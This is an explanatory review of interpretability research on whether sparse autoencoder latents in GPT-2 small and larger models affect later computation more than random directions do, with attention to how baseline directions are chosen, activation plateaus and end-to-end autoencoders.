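# Do sparse autoencoder latents capture more of a model's computation than random directions, and do the relations between latents matter?

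## Sparse autoencoder latents and the two claims under test

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts, called *latents*, that people can study one at a time. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained network runs. Training rewards the autoencoder only for describing the larger model's activity compactly, so it is an open question whether the latents correspond to anything the model uses in its computation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that latents carry more information about a model's computation than random directions do, and that the relations between latents matter.

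### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token has a vector, or list of numbers, that the model updates at each layer. These vectors are called *activations*. Much of the direct evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 768-dimensional activation space.

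Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, reads a vector through a linear map, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The paper also points out that the axes of the residual stream's vector space have no special status, because one could rotate the space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

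There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as coordinate 412, to mean anything by itself. The neurons inside a layer do define special axes, but they often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anyone looking for meaningful parts therefore has to consider any direction, not just individual coordinates or neurons.

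### How the autoencoder works

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each latent, its activation value:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the encoder's weight vector for latent i, b is a bias vector that all latents share, cᵢ is a bias for the single latent, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent with value zero is inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

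x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

The vector dᵢ is the latent's *decoder direction*. When the latent is active, it adds dᵢ, multiplied by its activation value, to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues give each dᵢ length 1.

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero at any one token. The average number of latents active per token is called the *L0*. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Later designs change the details (some keep only the k largest values), but they still use an encoder, a decoder and a dictionary of directions.

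For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions and the autoencoder has three latents. Let the shared bias be b = (1, 1) and the decoder directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, let the encoder weights equal the decoder directions and let every cᵢ be −0.5. Subtracting b from the activation x = (4, 2.5) gives (3, 1.5).

| Latent | wᵢ · (x − b) | After adding cᵢ | Activation value |
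|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the reconstruction is (1, 1) + 2.5·(1, 0) + 1.0·(0, 1) = (3.5, 2). It differs from the true activation by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.5. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.35, so the loss at this token is 0.85.

Real autoencoders are much larger. Joseph Bloom's set for GPT-2 small, which Giglemiani and colleagues used, has about 25,000 latents per layer, or 32 per dimension of the residual stream. The autoencoders were trained on 300 million tokens of web text, according to the accompanying page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*. At the layer Giglemiani and colleagues studied, a well-reconstructed activation has about 21 active latents on average.

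Two scores recur in the literature, both part of *SAEBench* (2025), a standard suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. *Explained variance* is the fraction of the variance in the original activations that the reconstruction preserves (*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, 2025). For the *automated interpretability score*, a second language model describes a latent from examples and then predicts which new texts activate it. The score is the share of its predictions that are correct (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

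### Why there are more directions than dimensions

The reason to describe 768 numbers with 25,000 directions comes from a theory of how networks store information. The first part of the theory, the *linear representation hypothesis*, is that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. A feature here is a variable the model itself uses. If several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this format is natural for a network because each layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

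In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small represents the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and they argue that a claim of linearity becomes testable only once one fixes the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on games of Othello. A linear read-out of whether a square held a black or a white stone was right 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead tested whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.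 A sparse autoencoder more or less assumes that features are directions, since its decoder can only add directions together.

The second part of the theory is *superposition*, the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Only 768 mutually perpendicular directions fit into 768 dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. The usual measure of alignment is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In the worked example, d₁ and d₂ have cosine similarity 0, while d₁ and d₃ have −0.6. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero (the standard deviation is 1/√768, or about 0.036).

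Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed superposition arising in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The model can store more features when they are rare because rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere with each other.

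### The two claims

Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations out of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents and compared their effect on GPT-2 small with that of real activations and random points. Their first claim is that "SAE latents encode more information about model computation than random directions do". They base this on the finding that a push towards an artificial activation made of latents disrupted the model's final layer sooner than a push towards a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

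The second claim denies what they call the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis, which treats an activation as an unordered collection of latents. If the hypothesis were true, adding up the decoder directions of any set of latents with plausible sparsity and strengths would produce something equivalent to a real activation. But they found that artificial activations came closer to real ones when they also matched how similar the chosen latents' directions were to one another.

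Both comparisons use whole activations, each made up of about twenty latents, rather than single latents. An advantage over random points could therefore come from how the latents combine or from how strongly each one is active. "Information about model computation" is an interpretation of a narrower measurement of how far an activation must be pushed before the model's later activations change sharply.

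A direction can be said to encode computation in at least three senses. The weakest is that people can tell what it represents, as when a latent is active on legal citations and little else. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already contains the logical AND of every pair of its input features, in a form that a linear read-out can recover. Later layers may not use any of these ANDs. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) raise a related worry in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, that an autoencoder may find a latent only because a concept is frequent in the training text.

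A direction may also help reconstruct activations, as measured by explained variance, even if the model doesn't use it. Hänni and colleagues warn that even a direction accounting for 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the corresponding concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds an empirical reason for caution, reporting that autoencoders with frozen random parts come fairly close to fully trained ones on several standard scores. Some reconstruction tests replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. These tests involve the later layers, but they score the reconstruction as a whole and don't show which latents mattered.

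The third sense is that the later layers respond to the direction. Only this sense is directly about computation. It is also an independent check because, as Bricken and colleagues note, a sparse autoencoder is trained without using what its directions do to the model's output. Still, such a response does not prove that a latent is a feature. If an experimenter puts a vector into the residual stream and the output changes, the later layers are sensitive to that vector, but the model may never produce it on ordinary text.

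### Why a model should respond differently to different directions

In superposition, feature directions are only almost perpendicular, so one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. This noise is called *interference*. Suppose a layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, and their cosine similarities to this one are the typical size for random directions, 0.036, the reading is off by about 0.036 × √20, or 0.16, so an absent feature reads as roughly 0.16 instead of 0.

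One layer can tolerate this interference, but a deep network must keep it from building up. Hänni and colleagues studied a case where features are either on or off and the network must compute the AND of every pair. With one neuron per pair, m features would need about m²/2 neurons, but their construction needs far fewer. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are on. To find out whether a particular pair is on, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both features, which mostly removes the effect of neurons that fired because of other pairs. Stacking such layers can make the remaining error grow exponentially, so their proof adds an error-correction layer after each step, which returns the same features with much less interference. A network built this way, with a width of roughly m^(2/3), can run a circuit m features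 wide and many layers deep, provided few features are active at once.

If trained language models do something similar, they should remove small errors in a feature's reading but let large ones through. A perturbation of length 10 in a random direction shifts the reading of a typical feature by about 10 × 0.036, or 0.36, and does so for thousands of features at once. A perturbation of the same length along one feature's direction shifts that feature's reading by the full 10. If it points towards another real activation, it switches on that activation's features and switches off the present ones, perhaps 40 in all, so each reading shifts by about 1.6 if the features are equally strong and nearly perpendicular. Perturbations concentrated on fewer features should therefore cross the correction threshold at shorter lengths.

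This prediction comes from a simplified model and applies only loosely to GPT-2, because the proofs concern on-or-off features and very large networks. The premise that a random direction spreads thinly over many features also holds only imperfectly in practice. When Heimersheim and Mendel fed random directions into a sparse autoencoder, anywhere from 10 to 20,000 latents became active, most often around 30, though they were not sure that using the encoder this way was valid. They also concede that a network may behave oddly on activations outside its usual range without any error correction.

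### The basic experiment

The test runs the model on a text and records an activation A at an early layer (the *base activation*). It then replaces A with A + αD, where D is a direction of length 1, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how far the result has moved from the undisturbed run. Repeating this with increasing α gives a curve of distance against α. Giglemiani and colleagues used texts of ten tokens and changed only the last token's activation, at the point where it enters the second of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They raised α to 50 in 100 steps of 0.5, which makes the largest change comparable in length to a typical activation there, about 56.

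Researchers measure the movement in two ways. *L2 distance* is straight-line distance, here between the two runs' activations after the last layer. *KL divergence* compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. It is the sum over all tokens of p·ln(p/q), where p is a token's original probability and q is its perturbed one, and it is zero when the two sets agree. If the model originally gave two possible tokens 90% and 10%, and the push changes these to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.5) + 0.1·ln(0.25), or about 0.23.

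KL divergence has the advantage of measuring only effects that reach the output, but it can also create the pattern that the experiment is meant to detect. Giglemiani and colleagues found that its curve stays flat and then jumps even when they perturb the final layer's activation, just before the model converts it into scores for each token. No computation remains at that point that could correct an error. They therefore relied mainly on L2 distance and reported KL divergence alongside it.

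On either measure, the curve typically rises slowly at first (the *activation plateau*) and then steeply (the *blow-up*). A model has greater *directional sensitivity* in a direction if a shorter push that way causes the blow-up. In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 small has plateaus around real activations, and that pushes towards other real activations cause the blow-up at a shorter length than random pushes do. By September, Heimersheim was less confident in the second result because much of the difference might come from the choice of random directions.

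## What a fair random direction is

Whether a direction counts as unusually sensitive depends on the random directions it is compared with. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the effect of a perturbation can vary by as much as three orders of magnitude with its direction, so length alone is a poor guide to the effect. If the method for drawing random directions favours ineffective ones, almost any other direction will look important to the model.

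### Five ways to draw a direction

Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim compared five methods in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Let A be the base activation, and let R and R′ be the model's activations on two unrelated texts. Let μ be the mean of real activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Let C and C′ be two independent draws from the normal distribution N(μ, Σ), called *covariance-matched random activations*.

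| Direction | Vector before scaling |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | z, with every coordinate drawn from N(0, 1) |
| Covariance-matched difference | C − A |
| Covariance-matched mixture | C − C′ |
| Real difference | R − A |
| Real mixture | R − R′ |

The experiment divides each vector by its length to get a direction D of length 1, then adds αD to A as before. A *difference direction* points from the base activation towards a target, so it subtracts the base activation as well as adding the target. A *mixture direction* uses two activations unrelated to the base.

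### Why isotropic directions are weak

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along one main axis and 1 along each of the other 99. An isotropic direction is equally likely to point any way, so on average 1% of its squared length lies along the main axis. For a direction drawn to match the activations' covariance, with the mean subtracted, the expected share is 100/(100 + 99), or about half. If both are scaled to length 10, the isotropic push typically moves the activation by about 1 along the main axis, and the covariance-matched push by about 7. If the later layers depend mostly on the main axis, because texts differ mostly along it, the isotropic push will have a much smaller effect.

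GPT-2 small behaves roughly as this example suggests. Heimersheim and Mendel tried isotropic directions in their original experiment, found that the model was far less sensitive to them than to covariance-matched ones, and stopped using them. Lee and Heimersheim found that at a later layer, too, covariance-matched mixtures changed the output significantly more than isotropic directions did.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that the decoder directions in Joseph Bloom's autoencoders for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small are not isotropic either. A latent might therefore outperform isotropic random directions just by pointing where activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses it as a variable. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which tests the effects of steering a model along latents, still uses isotropic controls, drawing its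 random vectors uniformly from the sphere.

### Reconstruction errors against random noise

Research on autoencoder errors gives the clearest example of how a weak baseline can affect a result. An autoencoder's reconstruction always lies some distance ε from the original activation. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) tested whether these errors are harmless noise. He replaced GPT-2 small's activations with their reconstructions and, in a separate run, with isotropically random points at the same distance ε from the originals. If the errors were just noise, the two replacements should have changed the model's predictions about equally.

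Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did, depending on the layer. Gurnee checked some simple explanations for this gap. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but shortening an original activation to the same length without changing its direction had almost no effect. Errors at many tokens might also compound, but the gap stayed above a factor of two when he replaced the activation at only one token. The gap varied a great deal from token to token. When he compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points for the same token, some produced about as much KL divergence as the average random point, and others produced far more.

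The first possible cause Gurnee listed was that the isotropic baseline might be a bad one. He gave the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which activations occupy only 500 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the rest. About half of the squared length of an isotropic push of length ε would then lie in the dimensions the model mostly ignores, leaving an effective length of about 0.71ε.

A reader commenting on Gurnee's post proposed another explanation, in which the large KL divergence is a sign that the autoencoder works. If the autoencoder had found the right feature directions but got their strengths slightly wrong, its errors would lie along a few features. Error correction would then remove isotropic noise but not these errors. Gurnee thought the explanation had to be more complicated, because this one predicts that reconstructions should always do unusually large damage, and many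 did not.

Lee and Heimersheim reran the test with mixture directions. They reproduced the gap between reconstructions and isotropic noise, but random points displaced by ε along a mixture direction did about as much damage as the reconstructions. At layer 6, covariance-matched mixtures came close to the reconstructions for autoencoders with a range of L0 values. The match was looser elsewhere. According to Lee's longer forum version of the paper (2024), the reconstruction does more damage than the covariance-matched mixture at some layers and less at others, for reasons he had not worked out.

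So on average the errors no longer look pathological. They still beat isotropic noise by a factor of two or more, though hardly anyone would call a reconstruction error a feature. Beating isotropic noise is therefore poor evidence that a latent, or any other direction, is a feature.

### Difference directions also remove the base activation

Matching the covariance does not by itself make a comparison fair, because a difference direction does two things at once. Take a target R with the same length ℓ as the base activation A, and suppose the two are perpendicular, as independent vectors in many dimensions would be if they were centred on zero. Then

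‖R − A‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖A‖² − 2R·A = 2ℓ²

Half the direction's squared length, ℓ², comes from the term −A, which removes the base activation. The other half comes from adding the target.

Real activations are usually not perpendicular, because they share a common mean. If their cosine similarity is c, the share of the squared length that points straight back along A is (1 − c)/2. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) gives an extreme case, a model called UniAR, where two random text activations in the middle layers have an average cosine similarity of 0.75. The share there would be one eighth. In GPT-2 small, a typical activation entering the second layer has length 56, and Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance between two activations there at about 50. These figures give a rough estimate of 0.6 for the cosine similarity and one fifth for the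 share.

Even with a smaller share, the push still replaces the base activation rather than adding to it. If L is the distance from A to R, moving a length α towards R gives

A + αD = (1 − α/L)·A + (α/L)·R

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the average distance between two real activations is about 82. Pushing a base activation 41 units along the difference direction, towards another activation at that distance, keeps half of the base and adds half of the other. A push of the same length along a mixture direction adds to the base activation without removing any of it. If the difference direction changes the output more, that may be because the model has lost half its information about the text. Adding a latent's decoder direction normally doesn't remove such information, so a mixture direction is the fairer comparison for a latent.

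### The sensitive-directions result and its correction

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported a result on difference directions, which point from one activation to another. They took base activations from GPT-2 small on ten-token texts and pushed them towards either another real activation or a random one with matched covariance. In the cases they showed, the output changed after a smaller push when the target was real. They favoured error correction as the explanation, because a push towards a real activation should change a few hundred features at most, about half of them downwards, while a push towards a random one should change many more.

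They also considered trivial explanations, including that the effect might arise when the model converts activations into token probabilities. But the difference between real and random targets disappeared when they perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the layers in between seem to produce it. A commenter, LawrenceC, objected that the result doesn't require superposition, because any model that reads information along particular directions should react more to a push along those directions than to one nearly perpendicular to all of them. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not show whether superposition was present, but thought that some kind of error correction was still necessary to explain why the model is insensitive to small pushes.

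In their September correction, Lee and Heimersheim perturbed every token position at layer 6, using about 2 million tokens of web text, and raised the maximum perturbation length to 101. They measured the average KL divergence at each length. Difference directions changed the output more than mixture directions, whether the activations were real or covariance-matched. Real targets changed the output more than covariance-matched ones among difference directions, as in the original post, but this gap almost vanished among mixture directions. A rerun of these comparisons on 15 million tokens showed the same pattern.

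They concluded that subtracting the base activation had probably influenced the original finding, which made Heimersheim less confident in the July result.

That update seems right, but the explanation is incomplete. Both kinds of difference direction subtract the base activation, so the subtraction can produce a gap between them only if it has a stronger effect for one kind. The distance to the target, L, could cause this. Matching the covariance equalises the mean squared distance but not the typical distance. If a few real activations are very long, most real targets will be closer than most random ones, and a push of fixed length towards a closer target removes more of the base.

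Heimersheim and Mendel also ran a version of the test that rules this out. They rotated the activation towards the target, keeping its length constant, instead of moving it in a straight line. Rotating by an angle θ shrinks the base component to cos θ of its original size whatever the target, so it removes the same amount for real and random targets. Real targets still changed the output sooner. This version used the early layer and individual short texts, and no one has reported the same rotation at the scale of the later study. Lee and Heimersheim also caution that averages may hide a lot, since mixtures had a less clear-cut advantage over isotropic directions in individual curves. The original result is weaker than it looked, but it may not be purely an artefact.

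The choice of measure also matters. Lee's forum version reports that difference directions beat mixture directions at layer 2 as well, but only slightly when measured by L2 distance at the end of the model. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed towards artificial activations and towards random points at an early layer. Both pushes follow difference directions, and the comparison relied mainly on L2 distance. It therefore has the same flaw in principle, though perhaps to a smaller degree.

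### What mixture directions contain

Lee and Heimersheim chose mixtures partly because of what the linear representation hypothesis implies about them. If the hypothesis holds, an activation has roughly the same form as an autoencoder's reconstruction, a bias plus a weighted sum of directions, except that fᵢ is now the strength of a true feature and dᵢ is that feature's direction. Subtracting one activation from another cancels the bias:

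R − R′ ≈ [f₁(R) − f₁(R′)]·d₁ + [f₂(R) − f₂(R′)]·d₂ + …

The result is just a linear combination of feature directions. For example, suppose the French feature has strength 2 in both texts, the dogs feature has strength 3 in the first, and the contract feature has strength 4 in the second. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the French terms and leaves 3·d(dogs) − 4·d(contract).

Adding such a mixture can also give features negative strengths. In the example, if the base text is not a contract, the contract feature ends up with a strength of −4. A feature that can only be absent or present to some degree is never negative on ordinary text, and Lee and Heimersheim don't expect negative values to have much meaning in the model. Roughly half the terms in a mixture have this problem.

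Covariance-matched mixtures have a further one. Real activations probably form clusters, while a normal distribution is a single smooth cloud that also covers the empty space between them. One can see what this does to features by writing a covariance-matched draw as a blend of n real activations:

C = μ + [g₁(R₁ − μ) + … + gₙ(Rₙ − μ)]/√n

If the weights gᵢ are independent draws from N(0, 1), C has exactly the covariance of the n activations. So C is also a combination of features, but it contains a little of every feature that occurs in the n texts. A real mixture might involve about 40 features at full strength, while a covariance-matched one would involve thousands at low strength.

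This makes the near-tie at layer 6 harder to reconcile with the theory than it first appears. If the error-correction theory is right, real mixtures should clearly beat covariance-matched ones. Lee suggests that negative feature values may contribute to the small gap. Average KL divergence may also be too crude a measure, or the theory may be wrong that GPT-2 small corrects errors feature by feature.

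The derivation also limits what we can conclude from the rerun of Gurnee's test. If mixtures consist of features, then reconstruction errors that do as much damage as mixtures could also consist of features, as his commenter proposed. A mixture controls for where activations vary and how much, but it is not a sample of directions that the model ignores. Lee and Heimersheim also wanted a positive baseline, a direction they could trust to be a true feature, but did not have one.

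### When the baseline is too closely matched

*Finding features in Transformers* (2026) later used mixtures in larger models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. Its random directions were differences between the activations of randomly sampled web texts. The paper's reason for using them was that they lean towards the high-variance parts of activation space and so are harder to beat than isotropic directions.

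However, covariance matching can fail in some of these models because a few coordinates of their activations take enormous values. According to *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), these coordinates dominate the covariance matrix in Llama and Qwen models, so nearly all covariance-matched directions point the same way. The paper's main remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before drawing directions, leaving out the tokens that carry the extreme values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a vision model in which a single axis accounts for 96% of the variance, compared with about half in the worked example above. Random draws in that model would give almost the same direction every time, up to sign.

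A closely matched baseline may also contain the direction being tested. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show this for a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. The vector is a contrastive direction, the mean activation on one set of texts minus the mean on a matched set. They compared it with 320 random directions of each of three types: isotropic directions, directions within the eight axes along which activations vary most, and contrastive vectors rebuilt after randomly flipping the sign of each text pair's difference. They scaled every push to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, because pushes of equal length can change the model's output by very different amounts.

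The contrastive vector shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 4.2 on average.

| Random directions | 95th percentile of the shift | Draws that beat the contrastive vector | Standard deviation of cosine similarity to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.3 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Within the top eight axes | 3.8 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Sign-flipped | 4.1 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The vector's average effect passes Luo and colleagues' strict, preset statistical threshold against the isotropic directions and those in the top eight axes, but fails it against the sign-flipped ones. However, a quarter of the sign-flipped directions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the vector, and the four that beat it are near-copies, with similarities above 0.8. This baseline therefore can't easily be used to test whether the vector is specific, and the failure doesn't show that it is unspecific.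 Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosine similarities along with the result, which takes almost no extra work. The same precaution would help with latents, because a latent that lies along a high-variance axis will overlap with many covariance-matched directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, made the result depend less on the baseline. They built contrastive directions from at least 30 pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For their strictest control, they averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations from web text. They say the two constructions differ only in that the random pairs lack a shared concept, but the contrastive sentences were also written for the purpose, unlike the web text. They rotated activations at constant length, as Heimersheim and Mendel had done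 in one version of their test, so the rotation removes the same share of the base for every direction.

Their measure compares two directions with blends of the two. They first rescale each direction by the size of the push at which it breaks the activation plateau on its own, which removes any difference in raw sensitivity. They then fit an exponent p to the points at which the blends break the plateau. If p is 2, a blend breaks it at the same rescaled size as either direction alone. If p is larger, a blend needs a larger rescaled push, which means the model is more sensitive to the unblended directions than to their blends. When the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even blend needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone.

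Isotropic directions and the axes of greatest variance both gave an average exponent of 2.03, and the random differences gave 2.05. Contrastive directions gave 2.42 (95% confidence interval 2.29 to 2.62), and their exponents were also above 2 in five other models. An exponent of 2.42 means that an even blend has to go about 6% further than either direction alone, compared with less than 1% further for the random differences. The effect is modest, but it is similar against weak and strict baselines, unlike the result for raw sensitivity. The measure is also narrower, because it only tests whether a model responds more strongly to two directions than to their blends. A direction can pass that test without the model being more sensitive to it than to a random one.

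## Pushing a model along a single latent's direction

The simplest way to test one latent is to add a multiple α of its decoder direction d to an activation and measure how the model responds. The experimenter picks a latent that is *live*, meaning it activates on some texts, but is inactive on the current one. Adding αd then raises the latent's strength from zero to roughly α, as if its concept had appeared. The experimenter repeats this with larger values of α and compares the resulting curve with those for random directions of the same length. If the model uses the latent as a variable, the latent's curve should rise at a smaller α.

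### Removing a latent and doubling it

Jack Lindsey described a similar early test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. He then multiplied the activation of an already active latent by either 0 (*ablation*) or 2 (*doubling*) and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose on average. He compared this with the effect of other perturbations of the same length.

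Changing a latent did more damage than moving the activation in an isotropic random direction. Lindsey warned that random directions were arguably a weak baseline, because an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations will probably concentrate its directions in the more important dimensions. He added stronger controls and concluded that the results generally supported the idea that changing latents is an effective way to change the model's output. The work was preliminary, and Anthropic asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

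Ablation had a much greater effect than doubling, as Lee and Heimersheim point out. If the latent has activation value 8, ablation adds −8d and doubling adds +8d. Both move the activation by 8, so the length of the push can't explain the difference. But ablation removes information about the text, while doubling only strengthens information that is already there. A later layer that responds only to whether a feature is present would change its output when the value falls from 8 to 0, but not when it rises from 8 to 16.

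Lee and Heimersheim connect this asymmetry with the strong effect of difference directions, which also remove part of the base activation. A large ablation effect is therefore hard to compare with the effect of a random push, which doesn't remove anything in particular. It is fairer to compare a random push with doubling an active latent or switching on an inactive one.

### Latents against covariance-matched mixtures

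Lee and Heimersheim switched on inactive latents at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For each token, they randomly chose a live latent that was not active in that context. They used the same 2 million tokens and maximum length of 101 as in their comparison of baselines.

We can estimate a latent's normal strength from the distance between two real activations, which averages about 82 at this layer. If each activation has about 30 active latents, with none shared, and all 60 are equally strong and nearly perpendicular, then each has a strength of about 82/√60, or roughly 11. This rough estimate suggests that much of the curve covers strengths that a single latent rarely reaches on ordinary text.

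Latents from every autoencoder tested changed the output more than isotropic directions did. Some autoencoders' latents had a larger effect than covariance-matched mixtures and others had a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and its L0. Within each type, latents from autoencoders with a lower L0 had a stronger effect. Lee's forum version adds that latents already active in the context generally showed the same pattern.

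The L0 result might mean that forcing an autoencoder to use fewer latents makes it find the directions the model relies on, which would be good news for sparse autoencoders. Lee notes another possible explanation, that low-L0 latents could just be more aligned with the axes along which activations vary most. The training objective makes this plausible, because an autoencoder that can use only a few directions at each token reduces its error most by choosing directions that account for a lot of variance.

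The mixture baseline doesn't rule out variance as the reason, because it matches the variance of activations overall but not along any particular latent. A stricter test would pair each latent with random directions along which activations vary as much as they do along the latent. If low-L0 latents still had the larger effect, variance could not be the reason.

### Autoencoders trained to preserve the output

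An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, including details that may not affect the model's output. Dan Braun and colleagues instead trained *end-to-end* autoencoders to minimise the KL divergence between the model's output on the original activation and its output on the reconstruction. A second version also penalises reconstruction errors in later layers, because the first might preserve the output through different computations in those layers.

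Lee and Heimersheim compared latents from three autoencoders with similar L0 values: 30.9 for the ordinary one, 27.5 for the end-to-end one and 31.4 for the end-to-end version with the extra penalty. Pushing along the plain end-to-end latents changed the output least, although end-to-end latents should do well if this test measures a latent's importance to the computation. For short pushes, ordinary latents also changed the output more than those from the version with the extra penalty, but the gap shrank as the pushes got longer.

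They had expected the opposite. They attribute the result to end-to-end latents being more isotropic, and so pointing less often along the axes along which activations vary. Lee's forum version also suggests that the end-to-end autoencoder reaches its low KL divergence by using space outside the region where activations normally lie. That would be an undesirable shortcut, because the autoencoder would preserve the output without finding the model's own variables. They were unsure whether the second version of the autoencoder does this too.

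Pushes along the autoencoders' reconstruction errors give some support for this. For ordinary autoencoders, the KL divergence grew much as it did along covariance-matched mixtures. For both end-to-end types, it stayed low until the push reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. End-to-end training had evidently shaped the errors so that short pushes along them changed the model's output little, even though the errors themselves were large.

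There are also two reasons to doubt that the result counts against end-to-end autoencoders. Lee and Heimersheim say that comparing them with other autoencoders at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end autoencoders preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents. Pushing along every latent's direction by the same length may also be unfair, because end-to-end training depends on the effect a latent has at its normal activation values. If a latent's direction has half the effect per unit of length but its typical activation is twice as large, the latent matters just as much to the reconstruction but looks half as important in this test.

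### Contrastive directions draw a stronger response

These experiments lacked a direction that was likely to be a real feature. *Finding features in Transformers*, from March 2026, used contrastive directions for this purpose, with three changes of concept, from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell, and from male to female. For each change, it averaged activations over thirty prompts of each kind. The prompts were matched so that they differed only in the concept, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin.

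They then took ten new prompts of the first kind and rotated the last token's activation along the contrastive direction, keeping its length constant. They did this at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 7 of Qwen 3 1.7B, the earliest layers for which they had autoencoders. They measured the response as L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. Their random directions were mixtures of web-text activations.

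They rotated each activation along the decoder directions of ten of the latents most active on that prompt. They also tried latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary, and latents active on prompts of the opposite kind, such as Mandarin latents on an English prompt.

In all three models, contrastive directions broke the activation plateau at much smaller angles than latents or random directions did. In most cases the latents looked like random directions, and the method of choosing them made little difference. The pattern also held on Gemma when the directions were added in a straight line, when KL divergence or cosine distance was the measure, and at layer 8.

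In Qwen, rotating the activation about 20 degrees from English towards Mandarin was enough to make about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, according to one of the authors in a reply to a comment. The response peaked at roughly this angle. This rotation keeps 94% of the original activation (cos 20°) and adds a component about a third as long (sin 20°).

The paper presents the result as evidence against the view that autoencoders find the features a model computes with. The result fits reasonably well with the earlier findings in GPT-2 small, where latents beat isotropic random directions but often failed to beat stricter baselines.

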